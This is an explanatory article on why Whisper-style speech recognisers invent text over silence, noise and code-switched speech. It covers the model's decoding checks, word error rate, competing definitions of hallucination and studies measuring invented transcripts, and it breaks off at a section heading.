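# Hallucination in Whisper-style speech recognisers on code-switched and unfamiliar speech, and how it is measured

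## How Whisper turns sound into text

Whisper is a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in September 2022. It is a neural network that turns recorded speech into text, with labels for 99 languages. Most of its transcripts follow the recording closely, but some contain sentences that nobody spoke. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short clips of English interviews through it in the spring of 2023 and found invented text in 1.4% of the transcripts. In one clip, a speaker retelling a fairy tale gets as far as "Cinderella danced with the prince and...", which Whisper transcribed correctly before adding "Thank you for watching!" In December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, the team retested the 187 clips that had produced invented text, and 12 still did.

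A hallucination is fluent text with no basis in the audio. In a recognition error, such as writing "take" when the speaker said "pick", the wrong word still comes from a real sound. Following one stretch of audio through the model helps show where a whole extra sentence can come from.

### One 30-second window

Whisper works on 30 seconds of sound at a time. It pads shorter clips to that length, and the code that OpenAI publishes on GitHub slides the window along longer files. The first step turns the sound into a spectrogram, a grid recording how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, the paper that introduced Whisper, take slices 25 milliseconds long, one starting every 10 milliseconds, and measure 80 frequency bands in each. Thirty seconds of audio therefore becomes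 a grid of 3,000 slices by 80 bands. (The later large-v3 version uses 128 bands.)

The encoder then turns this grid into vectors, which are lists of numbers, without producing any text. Two small layers halve the number of time steps to 1,500, one for every 20 milliseconds. A stack of Transformer layers, which large language models also use, then mixes information between the time steps, so that each vector describes a moment of sound in the context of the sound around it.

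The decoder writes the text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It bases each new token on the tokens already written and on the encoder's 1,500 vectors. Through cross-attention, it gives each vector a weight and takes the weighted sum. When it writes "prince", most of the weight should fall on the fraction of a second in which the speaker said the word. The weights always add up to one, so the decoder receives a weighted sum even when the recording contains no speech.

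In symbols, if *x* is the audio and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on are the tokens, the probability of a transcript is a product over its tokens:

P(*y* | *x*) = ∏ P(*y*ₜ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁, *x*)

Without *x*, the decoder would do ordinary next-word prediction, like a language model. Its learned expectation of which text is likely is called the decoder prior. Clear speech largely determines the next token, but when the audio contains only hum or silence, the prior largely determines it. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) attributes both invented sentences and repetition loops to this reliance on the prior. Hugging Face's model card for Whisper large-v3 gives much the same explanation, but as a hypothesis. Radford and colleagues suspect that the prior also accounts for part of Whisper's strength on difficult audio, though they could not separate its contribution from the encoder's.

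Before any words, the decoder writes a short header of special tokens. The header starts with a marker for the start of the transcript, followed by a token that names one of 99 languages. Each window gets only one language token, which is a handicap when a speaker changes language partway through. A user can set the language by hand or let the model detect it. The best Whisper model detected the language correctly on 80.3% of clips from FLEURS, a collection of sentences read aloud in 102 languages, counting only the 82 languages that its training data covered. OpenAI trained the model to write a no-speech token in place of the language token when a window contains no speech.

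The task token comes next. It is either "transcribe" or "translate", and translation is always into English. A further token can switch off time markers. The transcript then begins and runs until the decoder writes an end token. To leave a window blank, the decoder must write the end token straight after the header, choosing it over every possible first word.

Encoder-only recognisers, trained with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), instead label each frame of audio with a letter, a word piece or a blank, then merge the repeats and drop the blanks. They do not generate text beyond these labels. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) tested one such recogniser on 8,732 clips of city sounds. It produced output on 13.52% of them, compared with 99.97% for Whisper large-v3.

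### From one window to the next

On a long recording, the time markers Whisper writes in one window set where the next window starts. If a sentence runs past the end of a window, the decoder writes only the sentence's starting time, and the next window begins there. A wrong time marker can therefore make Whisper skip speech or transcribe it twice.

The other link between windows is text. Whisper can feed the previous window's transcript to the decoder as context, and OpenAI's transcription function does so by default, according to the settings listed on Mintlify, a documentation site. Radford and colleagues trained the model this way, hoping that earlier text would help resolve ambiguous sounds. For example, a name heard clearly earlier should be easier to recognise when somebody mumbles it. But an invented sentence in one window also becomes context for the next.

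### When the first attempt fails a check

At every step the decoder assigns a probability to each possible next token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token each time. For long recordings, Radford and colleagues use beam search, which extends five partial transcripts at each step and keeps the five results with the highest probability overall. They found that greedy decoding fell into repetition loops more often.

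The program then checks the finished window with two numbers:

- The average log-probability is the mean of the natural logarithms of the token probabilities. The threshold is −1, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 37%. Anything lower fails.
- The compression ratio compares the size of the text before and after the gzip program has compressed it. Repeated phrases compress extremely well, so a ratio above 2.4 suggests a loop.

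If the text fails either check, the decoder tries again, this time drawing each token at random. The probability of drawing token *i* is proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*), where *z*ᵢ is the decoder's score for that token and *T* is the temperature, so a higher temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance. The first retry uses a temperature of 0.2, and each further retry raises it by 0.2, up to 1.0. Above 0.5, the program also stops supplying the previous window's text.

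Retrying at higher temperatures gets the decoder out of loops, but Whisper's developers acknowledge, in an answer quoted by the GDELT Project, which monitors the world's news media, that text from the highest temperatures is "less likely to be correct". It also varies from run to run. That may be why Koenecke and colleagues got two different invented recipes from the same clip about bread and peanut butter, a month apart, with the temperature set to its default of 0. They took the variation as a possible sign that Whisper relies too heavily on language modelling, but random retries would also produce it.

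A third number, the no-speech probability, can stop retries instead of triggering them. It is the probability the decoder gives to the no-speech token. Radford and colleagues found it unreliable alone, so the program treats a window as silent only if this probability exceeds 0.6 and the average log-probability is below −1. OpenAI changed the program to skip further attempts once a window meets this condition (SemanticDiff, *Avoid computing higher temperatures on no_speech segments*). A later correction stopped the program from counting a failed compression check as a sign of silence (SemanticDiff, *Bugfix*).

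The rule can miss invented text. If the no-speech probability is 0.95 but the decoder has written a stock phrase and given it a high probability, the average log-probability passes the check and the phrase stays in the transcript. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) notes that Whisper still invents and repeats text with these checks in place.

Some programs that run Whisper omit these checks. Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a popular program for serving models to many users, has none of the three thresholds and no setting for previous text. Hugging Face's sample code has them, but it computes the compression ratio on tokens, with a threshold of 1.35, and turns previous text off. Two studies of Whisper large-v3 may therefore test the same weights with quite different checks and settings.

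### Word error rate

The usual score for a recogniser is the word error rate (WER). A program lines up the output with a reference transcript, the correct text as a human wrote it, and counts the smallest number of edits that would turn one into the other:

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

Word error rate (WER) is (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*, where *S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and *N* is the number of words in the reference. If the reference is "please close the door", *N* is 4. The output "please close a door" has one substitution, for a WER of 25%. An empty output has four deletions, for 100%. "Please close the door thank you for watching" has four insertions and also scores 100%, although it contains every word the speaker said. "Thank you for watching this video" has four substitutions and two insertions, for 150%. For scripts without spaces between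 words, such as Chinese or Thai, researchers count characters instead of words and call the result the character error rate (CER).

WER counts harmless differences as errors, such as "you're" for "you are", so Radford and colleagues standardise spelling and formatting before they score. This cut WER by as much as half on several test sets. Scores from papers that standardise differently are not directly comparable.

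The decoding procedure for long recordings lowers the WER by about one percentage point. Radford and colleagues measured an average WER of 11.0% with greedy decoding across seven collections of long recordings. Beam search lowered it to 10.6%, and retrying at higher temperatures changed none of the figures at the precision they report. The silence check then lowered the average to 10.2%, and conditioning on previous text lowered it to 10.0%. On clips from Stephen Colbert's *Late Show*, however, conditioning on previous text raised the WER from 4.61% to 6.16%.

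### What the model learned from

OpenAI trained the original Whisper on about 680,000 hours of audio and accompanying transcripts from the internet. This method is called weak supervision because nobody has carefully checked the labels. The survey *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) treats Whisper as the most prominent example of weak supervision in speech recognition. The method was appealing because hand-checked collections were far smaller.

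Radford and colleagues filtered the data by removing transcripts that looked machine-made. They also inspected the sources on which an early model made the most errors, and found many partial or misaligned transcripts. They kept only a sample of the windows without speech. Transcripts that include information missing from the audio can directly cause hallucinations. Many of the training transcripts gave the speaker's name, which can rarely be inferred from the audio, so the models initially learned to write plausible names that were almost always wrong. A short round of extra training on transcripts without names fixed this.

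Most of Whisper's training data, roughly 438,000 hours, is English transcription. About 117,000 hours are transcribed speech in 96 other languages, and 125,000 hours pair non-English speech with English text. Most languages have fewer than 1,000 hours. Across languages, the word error rate halved for every sixteenfold increase in training data.

An automatic detector identified the language spoken in each clip, and the team compared it with the language of the transcript. If the two differed, they discarded the clip, unless the transcript was in English, in which case they used it as a translation example. The detector's mistakes therefore ended up in the training set. Whisper supposedly had 9,000 hours of Welsh translation data, more than for French or Spanish, but most of it was English speech with English captions that the detector had mislabelled as Welsh.

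### Mixed speech and unfamiliar speech

Sorting clips by a single language fits badly with the way many people talk. Code-switching means changing language within a conversation or a sentence, as in "mañana tengo un *meeting* con mi *boss*". The matrix language, here Spanish, sets the grammar, and the embedded language, here English, supplies the inserted words. Zolkepli writes that in Malaysia one sentence routinely moves between Malay, English, Mandarin and Tamil.

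Code-switched speech is one case of distribution shift, a difference between the speech a model was trained on and the speech it is tested on. Radford and colleagues measured its effect by comparing Whisper with a version of the older recogniser wav2vec 2.0 that was trained to transcribe LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. Both had a WER of 2.7% on clean LibriSpeech recordings, but on 13 other English test sets the older model averaged 29.3% and Whisper averaged 12.8%. Whisper's varied training data greatly reduced the problem but did not remove it. Its WER was still 16.2% on interviews in African American English and 36.4% on meetings recorded through a distant microphone.

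### Whisper in 2026

Several newer models are more accurate than Whisper. According to Zolkepli, NVIDIA's Canary-1B-v2 has an average word error rate (WER) of 8.1% on its 25 languages, nearly all European, against 9.9% for Whisper large-v3. On 1 December 2026 Mistral published its own comparison on 45 languages from FLEURS, *Voxtral Transcribe 3*, in which both of its new models have a lower WER than Whisper large-v3.

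Whisper remains in use. Fortune (2024) reported that developers had built it into everything from call centres to voice assistants. According to Zolkepli, large-v3 gets about 4.6 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, compared with 568,000 for its nearest open rival. Much of this is because Whisper covers many languages and its licence permits commercial use. Canary's better average on 25 languages does not help a developer working in a language it does not cover.

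Whisper's transcripts are also used as training data. OpenAI trained large-v3 on 1 million hours of web audio plus 4 million hours that large-v2 had transcribed. Distil-Whisper, a smaller and faster model, and the Japanese Kotoba-Whisper were trained on Whisper's transcripts, and NVIDIA used them to build Granary, the training corpus for Canary-1B-v2. Developers filter such transcripts because some are wrong. *MOSEL* (2024), an open collection of 950,000 hours of speech in European languages, describes Whisper transcribing entire Czech segments as the single word "Děkuji" ("thank you").

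The design of newer models does not necessarily prevent hallucination either. Voxtral Transcribe 3 also pairs an audio encoder with a text decoder, and Mistral starts that decoder from a general-purpose language model. Mistral found that larger language models gave better results on the names of medicines and places, so the decoder prior supplies part of the transcript here too.

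## What counts as a hallucination and what is another kind of error

A hallucination is fluent text with no basis in the audio. This definition excludes strings of stray letters, which no reader would take for speech. It also excludes wrong words that have some basis in the recording, so a transcript can get every word wrong and still contain no hallucination.

Whisper's developers, Radford and colleagues, made much the same distinction in 2022. They reported that larger models steadily made fewer hearing errors, such as confusing similar-sounding words, and that many of the remaining errors were unlike those of a human listener. These included repetition loops, missing words at the start or end of a segment, and "complete hallucination", a transcript that has nothing to do with the recording.

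Frieske and Shi (2024), in *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition*, define a hallucination as a transcript "semantically unrelated to the source utterance, yet still fluent and coherent". In one of their examples, a recogniser trained on audiobooks wrote several lines about a woman called Annabel when the speaker had described Captain Lake's clothes. They distinguish this from two other kinds of error. They call a mishearing, such as "miller made her roughly" for "millimeter roughly", a phonetic error, and a repetition loop, such as "a ay indeed ay ay ay ay" for "indeed ah", an oscillation.

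Frieske and Shi also found that hallucinations and loops can come from different flaws in the training data. They trained a recogniser on 360 hours of audiobooks, and other copies on the same data plus about 8% of extra pairs whose text did not match the audio. When every mismatched pair was different, the model hallucinated more often after the researchers added a burst of noise to the start of a recording. When the extra data repeated the same ten mismatched pairs, the model tended to loop. WER was of little use for detecting the hallucinating model, which scored 8.5% on clean recordings, against 7.3% for the model trained only on correct pairs.

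### One sentence, seven wrong transcripts

In an invented example, a speaker says "mañana tengo un meeting con my boss" ("tomorrow I have a meeting with my boss"). The reference has seven words, so each error adds about 14 percentage points to the word error rate (WER), whether a word is substituted, deleted or inserted.

| Output | Kind of error | Substituted | Deleted | Inserted | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
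| mañana tengo un mitin con my boss | Mishearing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14% |
| mañana tengo un meeting con my boss thanks for watching | Hallucination | 0 | 0 | 3 | 43% |
| mañana tengo un | Dropped speech | 0 | 4 | 0 | 57% |
| mañana tengo un meeting con my boss my boss my boss | Repetition loop | 0 | 0 | 4 | 57% |
| tomorrow I have a meeting with my boss | Translation | 4 | 0 | 1 | 71% |
| gracias por ver el video | Hallucination | 5 | 2 | 0 | 100% |
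| маньяна тенго ун митинг кон май босс | Wrong script | 7 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

WER ranks these outputs by how many words an editor would have to change, but it doesn't distinguish between kinds of error. The cut-off transcript and the loop both score 57%, though only the first leaves out the meeting and the boss. The Cyrillic line scores the same as the transcript with the invented sign-off "gracias por ver el video" ("thanks for watching the video"), although reading the Cyrillic aloud would more or less reproduce the speaker's sentence. The translation keeps the whole meaning but scores worse than both.

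A low score doesn't mean an error is harmless. *Mitin* is a real Spanish word for a political rally, so the mishearing at the top of the table reads naturally but is false. *Hallucination Benchmark for Speech Foundation Models* (Koudounas, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) gives a more dangerous example, in which "skip the medication" replaces "take the medication" and only one word is wrong.

Dropped speech can be just as hard to spot, because what remains may be a fluent sentence. In *AfriSwitch* (2026), a test of recognisers on African speech that mixes languages, a speaker describes building work in Swahili and uses an English phrase for plaster work. One system left the phrase out all three times and wrote fluent Swahili around the gaps. This error is an omission rather than a mishearing or an invention.

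Rahman (2026), in *Script collapse in multilingual ASR*, measured wrong-script output by the share of letters that belong to the expected writing system. With the language token set correctly, this share fell below 10% in 20 of 70 combinations of Whisper model and language. Whisper large-v2 wrote Bengali speech almost entirely in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, with only 0.7% of letters in Bengali script and a WER of 113%. On Somali, the smallest Whisper model wrote an average of 99.2% of letters in the right script, but its WER was 458% because it repeated text in a loop. Rahman's measure does not check the words, so a transcript in the wrong script may also contain mishearings.

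### Two real clips

*Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) includes two clips that show why counting inserted words fails as a way to find invented text. Both come from a collection of recordings people made at home on their phones.

In one example, the speaker said "ripped ocean jumper" and Whisper large-v3 wrote "Thank you." The alignment has two substitutions and one deletion, for a WER of 100%. It has no insertions, so counting insertions would miss this human-labelled hallucination.

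In the other example, the speaker said "hungry action hippos fruit" and Whisper small wrote "Humm reaction in hippos fruit?" This has two substitutions and one insertion, for a WER of 75%. The human label is "not a hallucination", which makes sense when the two lines are read aloud, because the end of "hungry" runs into "action" and sounds like "reaction". This mishearing has one insertion, while the hallucination has none.

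Counting runs of errors does not help classify these clips. *Anatomy of Industrial Scale Multilingual ASR* (2024), from AssemblyAI, a speech recognition company, counts how often per hour of audio a system makes *N* or more errors in a row. It calls a run of insertions or substitutions a fabrication, a run of deletions an omission, and any run of errors, whatever their type, a hallucination. With *N* set to 3, both clips contain a hallucination, but only the mishearing contains a fabrication. With *N* set to 4, neither clip has a long enough run to count. The rule suits long recordings better, because an invented sentence easily produces a long run, but it also counts any long stretch of dropped speech as a hallucination.

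Some cases are doubtful even when people judge each clip individually. A speaker in a legal recording said "patel para thirty eight page three hundred and fifty five", and Whisper medium wrote "How much is the tail?" The human label is "hallucination", although "the tail" sounds much like "Patel". Another recogniser turned "probably i i had asthma" into "What about Erasmus?", which has the same label and a similar resemblance in sound. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) places substitutions on a scale of similarity in sound, which fits these examples better than a yes-or-no test. When Atwany and colleagues had pairs of people review 500 transcripts, most of them badly wrong, the two reviewers agreed about 71% of the time.

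### Narrow and broad definitions

Researchers disagree about how broadly to define hallucination. The narrow definition depends only on sound. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) used it in *HALAS*, a collection of transcripts from seven recognisers run on English business calls. They told annotators to mark any word or phrase with "no phonetic correspondence with the content of the audio signal", judging from the recording and ignoring the reference transcript. The annotators agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 (kappa corrects for agreement by chance, and 1 is perfect). That is better than the 71% above, though the clips and the instructions both differed.

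Some authors add a condition about meaning. *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?* (2025), a study of Dutch speech recognition for older adults, defines hallucination as output with neither a phonetic nor a semantic relation to the reference. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* accepts that definition but notes that both relations are hard to estimate. It therefore tests only audio without speech, where there are no spoken words for the output to relate to.

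The broad definition covers any output that is not grounded as a transcript. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (Kuang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses it to find hallucinations to repair during decoding in recognisers built on large language models. The paper counts a failure as a hallucination when the model's expectations about language, or about its task, override the audio. Such failures include translation, transliteration (writing words in another script), sustained loops and the loss of most of what the speaker said. They also include following spoken instructions, as when a speaker says "please translate" and the model translates instead of writing those words down. The definition excludes ordinary omissions and substitutions of sound-alike words.

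Some papers use the term even more loosely. Koudounas and colleagues define hallucinations as output completely unrelated to the audio, but their benchmark counts "I bent to the retirement party", for "I went", as one. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), an evaluation on mixed English and Yoruba, reports that NVIDIA's Parakeet "hallucinates English" when it turns "mo love airports, but mo hate flying" into "Molov Airport Bomo eight flying". Nearly every part of that output matches a sound in the audio, so it is a mishearing by the definition used here.

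The definitions differ most on translation. Taken literally, the narrow rule makes "tomorrow" a hallucination when the speaker said "mañana", because it does not sound like the Spanish word. Barański and colleagues did not face this problem because they excluded recordings that were mostly not in English. If the test also covers meaning, a translation is not a hallucination, because its meaning came from the speaker.

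The argument for including it anyway is that someone who relies on a transcript for the speaker's exact words gets fluent English that the speaker never said, with no gap to show that anything is missing. Another argument is that both cases have the same cause in Kuang and colleagues' account, where the model's linguistic expectations outweigh the sound.

However, a bilingual listener can check a translation against the recording and confirm that every idea in it was spoken, which is impossible with an invented phrase such as "thanks for watching". The mechanism in Whisper also looks different. *Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models* (2026) traces the problem to the one language Whisper picks before it transcribes a window. Editing the encoder's representation of language made Whisper pick another language, and the transcript changed to match. The paper calls this failure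 "language confusion". *CoSE-E* (2026), a benchmark of mixed-language speech in business settings, calls it a "decoding-mode failure" and reports Whisper's results separately from those of other systems. The English–Yoruba evaluation also labels translation separately from hallucination. Most of these researchers seem to think the two should be kept separate. The distinction is also useful in practice, because a remedy that stops Whisper producing text during silence would not obviously stop it translating.

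Wrong-script output is easier to classify. If the letters spell out what the speaker said, the words have a basis in the audio and are not invented, though the error is still serious because the reader may be unable to use them. Rahman nevertheless calls such output a specific form of decoder hallucination, and Kuang and colleagues also include transliteration under hallucination.

Definitions must also settle whether a single inserted function word, such as "the", counts as a hallucination. In HALAS, thirteen words and phrases appeared among the marked hallucinations of all seven recognisers, including "the", "and", "but" and "that". Some hallucinations occurred in transcripts with a WER as low as 6.25%, equivalent to one wrong word in sixteen. The argument for counting inserted function words is that, like longer hallucinations, they have no source in the audio. Length is also a poor guide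 to harm. Koudounas and colleagues note that an inserted "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

One argument against counting a stray "the" as a hallucination is that such insertions would dominate the count. They usually don't change the meaning, so a rate made up mostly of them is a poor measure of how often a system invents a sentence. AssemblyAI's rule ignores single words whenever *N* is 2 or more. Atwany and colleagues compute a hallucination error rate (HER), the share of clips that a language-model judge labels as hallucinations, and instruct the judge to treat insertions that add no new content as language errors. A quick, unstressed "the" is also hard to hear on a poor recording. The arbitrator who settled disagreements for HALAS marked 14% of the examples as inaudible.

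Barański and colleagues also grade severity, so that minor hallucinations don't obscure serious ones. They had GPT-4o mini, a language model, sort the marked hallucinations into minor, moderate and severe. For Whisper large-v3, most were minor, but more than a quarter seriously distorted the meaning. Grading keeps the definition consistent while showing what share of the hallucinations matter.

A phrase that somebody really spoke is not a hallucination on either definition, even if it is one of Whisper's stock phrases. Such phrases are hard to classify in practice, because people do say "thank you". *MOSEL* treated one-word transcripts as hallucinations while acknowledging that some were correct. This is reasonable for so large a training corpus, since nobody can listen to it all and losing some correct transcripts does little harm. The same rule is less suitable for meeting minutes, where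 it would delete something a person said.

Zolkepli is stricter and does not call a clip a hallucination just because its transcript disagrees with a reference. To find hallucinations in large collections without annotators, Zolkepli looks for a token that occurs six or more times in a row, or for words written where a voice activity detector, which marks the parts of a recording that contain speech, finds none. Speakers also repeat themselves, so a run of repeated tokens can be correct. Zolkepli therefore built 1,440 clips in which a unit of speech occurs a known number of times, and measured the ratio of transcribed to spoken occurrences. For Whisper large-v3 the 95th percentile of this ratio was 1.00, so nearly all its outputs had no extra repeats. For the smaller large-v3-turbo it was 18.3.

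HALAS classifies loops by whether anyone said the repeated phrase. Annotators tagged the repeats "Looping" if the speaker had said the phrase once and "Looping Hallucination" if nobody had said it. For example, "my boss my boss my boss" would be tagged "Looping" if the speaker had said "my boss" once, while "thank you thank you thank you" over a silent line would be tagged "Looping Hallucination".

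### A taxonomy with a rule for each failure

One way to avoid the dispute is to give every kind of failure its own name and rule. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026; unrelated to the English–Yoruba study of the same name) does this for dictation, where the text goes straight into a person's message. In October and early November 2026 the team, who work for a company that makes dictation software, streamed recordings to eleven systems: nine commercial services and two open models they ran themselves, including Whisper large-v3. The recordings were 106 English messages read by one person, short clips in seven other languages (Arabic and Spanish in several varieties), and 400 composites, each made by splicing a clip in one language to a clip in another.

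A program lines up each transcript with the correct text and sorts the errors into four levels. Ordinary wrong, missing and extra words belong to the recognition level. These are the more specific rules that bear on hallucination and its neighbours:

| Level | Failure | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Missing stretch | Five or more words in a row are missing |
| Recognition | Cut-off ending | The last three or more words are missing |
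| Recognition | Invented text | Text for a clip without speech, or a short stock phrase in place of everything the speaker said |
| Output formatting | Wrong writing system | Most letters belong to a different script from the chosen language's |
| Language handling | Missing part | The system gets under 20% of the words in one language's part of a two-language recording |
| Language handling | Romanised part | Latin letters that are not English replace a missing part |
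| Language handling | Translated part | At least four words of English replace a missing part, and at least 15% of them are common function words |
| Before the model | Dropped audio | The app never sent the audio to the recogniser |

By these rules, "mañana tengo un" has a cut-off ending and "gracias por ver el video" is invented text. "Thanks for watching" at the end of a correct transcript counts as three extra words, not as invented text. A loop also counts only as extra words, because the taxonomy has no separate category for loops. The rule for invented text is therefore narrower than the narrow definition. It would exclude the "Thank you for watching!" that Whisper added to the story of Cinderella, but it does cover two short Spanish clips in which the team's own Whisper replaced all the speech with a stock phrase such as "Muchas gracias."

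The separate rules show differences that WER does not. On English read in a quiet room, Zoom Scribe had a WER of 7.4% and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe 7.3%. On whispered English they had 34.7% and 8.8%, because Zoom left out 28% of the words and GPT-Live 1%. AssemblyAI's Universal-3.6 Pro had a similar WER to Zoom on whispers, 30.5%, but it cut off the ending of 4 of the 16 messages and Zoom cut off none. Sixteen messages from one speaker are too few to conclude much from that last difference. There is stronger evidence that Zoom leaves out whispered words, because it also left out 23% of them across 107 other speakers who each whispered the same passage.

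Systems also transcribe Urdu in the wrong script. The open model Qwen3-ASR transcribed 17 of 20 Urdu clips mostly in Devanagari, even with Urdu selected, and Zoom, which has no Urdu setting, transcribed 19 of 20 in Latin letters. Spoken Urdu and Hindi are close, so a system may well have recognised many of the words and still produced a message an Urdu reader cannot send.

The levels describe where a failure shows up, which may not be where it started. Qwen3-ASR left out 32.2% of whispered words, but only 5.7% after the team relaxed the speech detector that ran before it, which suggests that the detector caused most of the omissions. The team could not run this check inside the commercial services, so some of the words missing there may also have been lost before reaching a model.

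Whether a word counts as extra depends on the reference transcript. Mansoor and colleagues scored the English messages against the script the reader was reading from, and again against a record of what the reader said, including repeats and self-corrections. On quiet English, using the second reference reduced extra words in Gemini's transcripts from 3.7% to 1.6% of the total, so more than half of its apparently extra words had been spoken. For ElevenLabs, the share fell only from 8.1% to 5.7%, so most of its extra words matched no speech.

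## Invented text over silence, music and noise

If nobody speaks in a recording, the correct transcript is empty and any words in the output are invented, which avoids most disputes over what counts as a hallucination. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) gives some typical examples, in which Whisper transcribed a jackhammer as "thank you", a car horn as "the train is coming up" and a rooster as "i'm the best".

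The usual measure is the emission rate, the share of clips without speech for which the model produces any output. Some researchers count only output that contains words. Published rates for Whisper large-v3 alone range from 21% to 100%, mostly because of differences in the clips, the settings and the way output is counted.

### What Whisper writes when nobody speaks

The largest collection of such transcripts is in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, by the Krakow team that later made HALAS. They assembled 301,317 clips, about 253,000 of them from AudioSet, a collection of labelled YouTube excerpts. Most of the rest came from FSD50K, a collection of labelled sound recordings, and UrbanSound8K, a collection of street noise. The team added 9,301 files of silence and artificial noise. They removed every clip labelled as containing speech, voices or singing.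 They also removed all the music, because the labels did not reliably separate songs from instrumentals.

They ran large-v3 with the language set to English and the temperature at 0. After they discarded transcripts made up only of punctuation or symbols, 121,378 clips still had text, an emission rate of 40.3%. Two phrases made up about 35% of that text, and the ten commonest outputs made up half. Some of the most frequent and most telling were:

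| Output | Share of invented transcripts |
|---|---|
| thank you | 24.8% |
| thanks for watching | 10.3% |
| so | 3.8% |
| thank you for watching | 2.6% |
| the | 2.5% |
| i'm not sure what i'm doing here | 0.5% |
| meow | 0.5% |
| subtitles by the amara.org community | 0.5% |

Amara is a website where volunteers subtitle videos. The team counted 41,231 different outputs, including at least one obscene threat. Only 1,270 of the outputs occurred more than once.

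Among 8,272 AudioSet clips, the emission rate varied modestly with the kind of sound, from 31% for background and environmental sounds to 49% for sounds with no clear source. Animal noises triggered repetition loops more often than other sounds did, and the repeated words were often ones such as "woof". It is debatable whether "meow" over a mewing cat is a hallucination, since it has some basis in the audio, but such cases are too rare to change the rate much.

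The most common invented phrase can change with the clips and settings. When Wang and colleagues ran the same model on UrbanSound8K, whose clips last at most four seconds, 55.2% of the transcripts were the single word "so", and only 8.5% were longer than five tokens.

### Why it writes anything

The common explanation is that the decoder relies mainly on its prior when the audio gives little evidence. The prior favours text that accompanied similar audio in training, such as the sign-off at the end of a video, and the decoder rarely produces an empty transcript.

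Experiments suggest that weak audio brings out extra text. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) tested recognisers on speech recordings with 30% of the audio blanked out. Whisper small inserted 51,797 words, 86% of them in repetition loops, and large-v3 inserted 10,365, 35% of them in loops. A recogniser's design affects the kind of text it inserts. When silence was put into the recordings, loops made up 57–60% of Whisper small's insertions but under 4% for Qwen3, a newer recogniser with a large language model as its decoder.

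The invented words come from the model. A silent file contains nothing to transcribe, so "thanks for watching" must come from what Whisper learned in training. Noise doesn't determine the words either. The Krakow team cut or repeated 200 clips to make versions of different lengths. Of the versions that produced text, only 18% to 31% produced the same text as the original clip.

Researchers are less sure that the decoder alone is responsible. Wang and colleagues found evidence for that explanation when they switched off three of the decoder's twenty self-attention heads, the parts that look back over the tokens already written. The emission rate on UrbanSound8K fell from 99.97% to 24.10%. The word error rate (WER) on clean audiobook speech rose from 2.12% to 3.57%, so those heads also help the model transcribe speech.

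But some of the difference between clips already exists in the encoder. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the encoder's vectors to predict which clips without speech would get past Whisper's silence check. For large-v3, the classifiers scored about 0.77 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the last encoder layers predicted best. Altering only the encoder's vectors also reduced the emission rate.

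In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) traced some of Whisper's bias towards likely phrases to its encoder. They made 700 artificial recordings in which a speaker says something unlikely, such as "white lice" where a listener would expect "white rice", and Whisper wrote the likelier phrase in 153 of them. These errors are mishearings, not text invented over silence, but they suggest that "decoder prior" is a slightly misleading name for something the whole model has learned.

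The idea that Whisper learned these subtitle phrases from its training data is a strong inference. OpenAI released the model's weights but not the data, so outsiders cannot check which captions accompanied silence or closing music. But the phrases are typical of online video in many languages. Zolkepli lists the Russian for "to be continued" and the Malay for "thank you for watching". *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) describes an interview transcript that ended with "Untertitel von" ("subtitles by") and a name.

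The closest thing to a direct test is Whisper's guessing of speaker names, which Radford and colleagues stopped by changing the training transcripts. Koenecke and colleagues offer weaker support, citing reporting that OpenAI used Whisper to transcribe more than a million hours of YouTube videos as training text for GPT-4. That reporting describes how OpenAI used the finished model, not what Whisper was trained on.

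Whisper has difficulty with the last step, choosing to stop. In training, a no-speech token replaced the language token on windows without speech, but in use OpenAI's program puts a language token there and only records the no-speech token's probability. The decoder therefore starts from a header that normally accompanied speech in training. This probably makes a blank transcript less likely, though that is an inference from the training format. The training data also included only a sample of the speechless windows, so the model had limited training in leaving them blank. Extra training on noise paired with empty transcripts reduces the text Whisper invents, which fits this account.

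Whisper's internal state differs between speech and noise. Glazer and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the decoder's internal values for 400 clips of speech and 400 of other sounds, focusing on sounds that Whisper had transcribed as coherent words. Classifiers using layers 10 to 28 of the decoder's 32 made no mistakes. However, they used the values at the final token, after the decoder had finished writing, so they may partly be distinguishing the transcripts, such as an audiobook sentence from "thank you", rather than the sounds. Testing the values before the first word would show whether the decoder has the information early enough to output nothing.

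### Clip length and noise around real speech

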